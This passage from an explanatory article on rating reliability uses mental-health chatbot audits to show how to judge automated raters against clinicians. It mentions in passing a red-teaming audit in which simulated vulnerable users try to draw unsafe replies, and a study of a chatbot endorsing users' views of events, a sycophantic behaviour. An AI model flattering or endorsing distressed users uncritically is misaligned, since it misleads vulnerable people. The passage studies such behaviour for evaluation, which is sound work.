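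$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.68}{100}} = 0.12$$

and the study could detect a gap of about 0.23 points. If one clinician scored all of the first chatbot's conversations and another scored all of the second's, the standard error would be 0.25 and the gap would have to be about 0.49. With 1,000 conversations per chatbot and the same clinicians, gaps of 0.07 would be detectable.

Having both chatbots talk to the same simulated users also makes the comparison more precise, because some users are harder to help than others. If half of the variance between conversations came from the user, this pairing would reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.12 to about 0.10.

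Researchers can therefore compare chatbots with ratings that would be too unreliable for judging single conversations. If the remainder variance in the empathy study were three times as large, the ICC would fall to 0.38, which both Cicchetti and Koo and Li classify as "poor". But a study with the same raters for both chatbots would need only about 170 conversations per chatbot to match the precision it had with 100 at the original variance. Low reliability means the comparison needs more conversations, but it doesn't bias the result.

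A clinician's leniency towards one particular chatbot doesn't cancel out when chatbots are compared. If clinicians' liking for a chatbot's style varied with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a comparison by two clinicians would have a standard error of at least 0.1 points, however many conversations they read. Only adding clinicians would lower that minimum.

#### How little two raters show about leniency

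The leniency component of 0.024 comes from a single gap of 0.24 points between two people. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.16 points in clinicians' leniency, but the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 0.03 points to more than the width of the scale.

A and B may have similar averages by chance. If the standard deviation of clinicians' averages were really 0.5, about one pair of clinicians in four would still have averages within 0.24 points of each other. The standard error for one rater would be about 0.5 with either 100 or 1,000 conversations, and using four raters who score 25 each would reduce it only to 0.26.

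A standard deviation of 0.5 is plausible, since the average empathy scores of the three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues recruited had a standard deviation of 0.63. The figures in the table above are best read as illustrations of the formula. A team that wants to report how well a chatbot does on an absolute scale needs a good estimate of how much experts differ, which two experts can't provide. Having the same experts rate both chatbots mostly avoids the problem if the team only wants to know which one is better.

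### Checking an automated rater

Researchers often validate an automated rater by showing that it agrees with experts at least as well as experts agree with each other. This standard is easy to meet when the experts agree poorly.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for SIM-VAIL, an automated audit of nine chatbots. In conversations of up to ten turns, a language model played users vulnerable to conditions such as depression or psychosis and tried to draw unsafe replies from the chatbot. The automated rater, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each exchange from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

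To check these scores, the team recruited 27 medical doctors in the United Kingdom and the United States. They gave 488 ratings to 375 single exchanges, using a 1–10 slider and without seeing the automated scores. Of these exchanges, 104 received ratings from at least two doctors. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.41 with each other and at 0.49 with the automated scores. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the automated ratings were at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

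#### The ceiling that human disagreement sets

Doctors' errors also limit how well anything else can agree with them. In the classical model of measurement, each rating is the sum of a true score and a random error. Here the true score is the average rating that many such doctors would give. The errors are unrelated, so the correlation between two doctors equals the reliability $\rho$ of one doctor. An automated rater that always gave the true score would correlate with one doctor at

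$$\sqrt{\rho} = \sqrt{0.41} = 0.64$$

The 0.64 is higher than 0.41 because only one of the two ratings now contains error. Even a perfect automated rater would not be expected to exceed 0.64, and 0.49 is about three-quarters of that.

Dividing 0.49 by 0.64 gives an estimated correlation of 0.77 between the automated rater and the true score. The correlation with the true score is 0.64 for a single doctor's rating and 0.76 for the average of two doctors' ratings. If the model holds, Weilnhammer and colleagues are right that the automated rater did at least as well as one doctor, and it did about as well as the average of two. But a correlation of 0.77 leaves about 41% of the variation in the true scores unexplained, so the comparison doesn't show that the automated rater is accurate.

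The test gets easier as the experts agree less with each other. If two experts correlated at only 0.10, an automated rater that correlated at just 0.4 with the true score would beat them, because it would correlate with each expert at about 0.13.

#### Other limits of the SIM-VAIL check

The 0.41 comes from only about 100 pairs of ratings, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.56, and the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.75. If the ceiling is 0.49, the automated rater is almost perfect. If it is 0.75, the rater's correlation with the true score is only 0.65. There is too little data to distinguish these possibilities, or even to show with confidence that the automated rater's 0.49 is higher than the 0.41.

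The way the team sampled exchanges also affects the comparison. They drew similar numbers from each of the automated rater's ten score levels, which ensured that the doctors saw both safe and harmful replies. This spread out the automated scores more than a random sample would have, which tends to raise their correlation with the doctors' ratings. The sampling probably raised the correlation between doctors by less.

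The team also subtracted each doctor's average from that doctor's ratings before calculating the correlations, so the 0.41 and 0.49 don't reflect how lenient each doctor was. The doctors' ICC for absolute agreement was lower, at 0.31.

The doctors may not have been the best reference either. Only ten reported a specialty. Six were family doctors, three were non-specialists, one was an anaesthetist and none was a psychiatrist. One of the study's authors, a psychiatrist, separately scored 270 whole conversations, and his scores had an ICC of 0.73 with the automated ones. But he had helped write the simulated users' instructions and build the audit, so his standards were probably closer to the rubric's than an outside psychiatrist's would be.

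Two automated raters, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, correlated at 0.91 on the overall risk of a conversation. That is reassuring about the team's choice of model, but both models could make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't replace agreement with experts.

#### Agreement with an average of experts

Many studies compare an automated rater with the average of several experts, which raises the ceiling further. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied how GPT-5.6 replied to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. They distinguished three behaviours: soothing the user, reframing the situation, and endorsing the user's interpretation of events or moral judgement of other people. Two clinically trained experts and two automated raters, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored 60 replies.

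On endorsement, the experts had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.40 with each other, but the automated raters reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. Chi and colleagues explain that averaging removes some of each expert's idiosyncrasies, so agreement with the average can exceed agreement between the experts. They warn against concluding that the automated raters outperformed the experts.

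A fairer comparison is with a hypothetical third expert as reliable as the other two. Under the classical model, that expert's ratings would correlate with the average of the other two experts' ratings at $\rho/\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. The third column of the table gives this value, treating kappa as roughly equal to a correlation.

| Behaviour | Two experts with each other | Third expert with their average (estimate) | Qwen with their average | Claude with their average |
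|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The automated raters would do worse than a third expert on soothing and reframing and better on endorsement. All six of their kappas would count as "substantial" on Landis and Koch's list, although some are below what an expert would achieve and others above. The advantage on endorsement is doubtful, because the interval for the experts' 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64. The team had also used Qwen's endorsement scores to pick replies with high and low endorsement, which probably raised Qwen's figure.

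Averaging has the same effect on raters who know much less. Chi and colleagues also asked members of the public to score the replies, with about three raters for each. On endorsement, the ICC among these raters was only 0.08, but their average had a kappa of 0.41 with the experts' average. They were still not good judges of endorsement, since their majority vote missed 12 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked.

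#### VERA-MH's 0.81 and 0.77

VERA-MH's automated rater, GPT-4o, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians. The consensus is a majority of three, which removes some individual errors and so tends to raise agreement with it. In a simple model where each clinician picks the right category 91% of the time and otherwise errs at random, pairs of clinicians agree about 83% of the time, as they did in the study. In this model, a fourth, equally accurate clinician would have an alpha of about 0.85 with the majority. GPT-4o's 0.81 is slightly below that, although its interval of 0.75 to 0.87 includes 0.85.

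Comparing the automated rater with individual clinicians avoids the problem. It disagreed with them in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and they disagreed with one another in 229 of 1,350. When Bentley and colleagues counted it as an extra rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76. On this evidence, it agreed with the clinicians about as well as another clinician from the same company would have.

Whether that is enough depends again on the use. For ranking chatbots it probably is, if the errors affect all chatbots similarly. For finding dangerous conversations, what matters is the share of them that the automated rater catches. Bentley and colleagues tested four models as automated raters and measured how many of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the "High Potential for Harm" category each model caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus (0.82) but caught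 the fewest (77.4%), while GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) but caught the most (84.9%). The differences are small, but a team that picked its automated rater by alpha alone could have picked the one that missed the most high-harm ratings.

### What a study should report

Readers can judge whether agreement is high enough for their purpose if a study reports a few facts about its double-rated conversations. The table shows what the empathy researchers would report.

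| What to report | Empathy study |
|---|---|
| Design | Two clinicians, 250 conversations, 100 scored by each alone and 50 by both; shared ones drawn at random, hidden and spread over five weeks |
| Number of shared conversations | 50 |
| Score distribution, from 5 down to 1 | A: 20, 20, 8, 2, 0; B: 12, 24, 12, 2, 0 |
| Exact agreement | 60% (95% interval 46% to 74%) |
| Mean difference | A higher by 0.24 points (0.05 to 0.43) |
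| One named coefficient | ICC for one rater, consistency, two-way random effects: 0.65 (0.46 to 0.79) |

Readers can judge from the design whether the agreement is likely to hold for the other conversations. Hayes and Krippendorff require that raters work independently, that the shared items approximate a random sample, and that researchers could find similar raters elsewhere. The third condition is easy to overlook, but if the only two raters helped write the rubric, others may not be able to reproduce their scores.

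The full table of paired scores would give readers the distribution, exact agreement and mean difference, and let them calculate any coefficient they prefer.

A report should give the coefficient's full name, including the weights for a kappa. For an ICC, Koo and Li ask researchers to state the software, the model (whether the raters stand for a larger group), the type (one rater or an average), the definition (consistency or absolute agreement) and the 95% confidence interval. Researchers should choose the coefficient before they see the results, so they can't pick the most flattering one.

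Testing whether agreement is better than chance adds little. Hayes and Krippendorff call that hypothesis irrelevant, because data must be close to perfectly reliable to be trusted. For example, the correlation of 0.41 between the SIM-VAIL doctors was significant at p < 0.001, but one doctor's rating was still a poor guide to another's.

If experts score several qualities, each one needs its own agreement figures. The three kappas between Chi and colleagues' experts average 0.63, which would count as substantial agreement. Reporting only that average would have hidden how little the experts agreed about endorsement, the behaviour the study was most concerned with.
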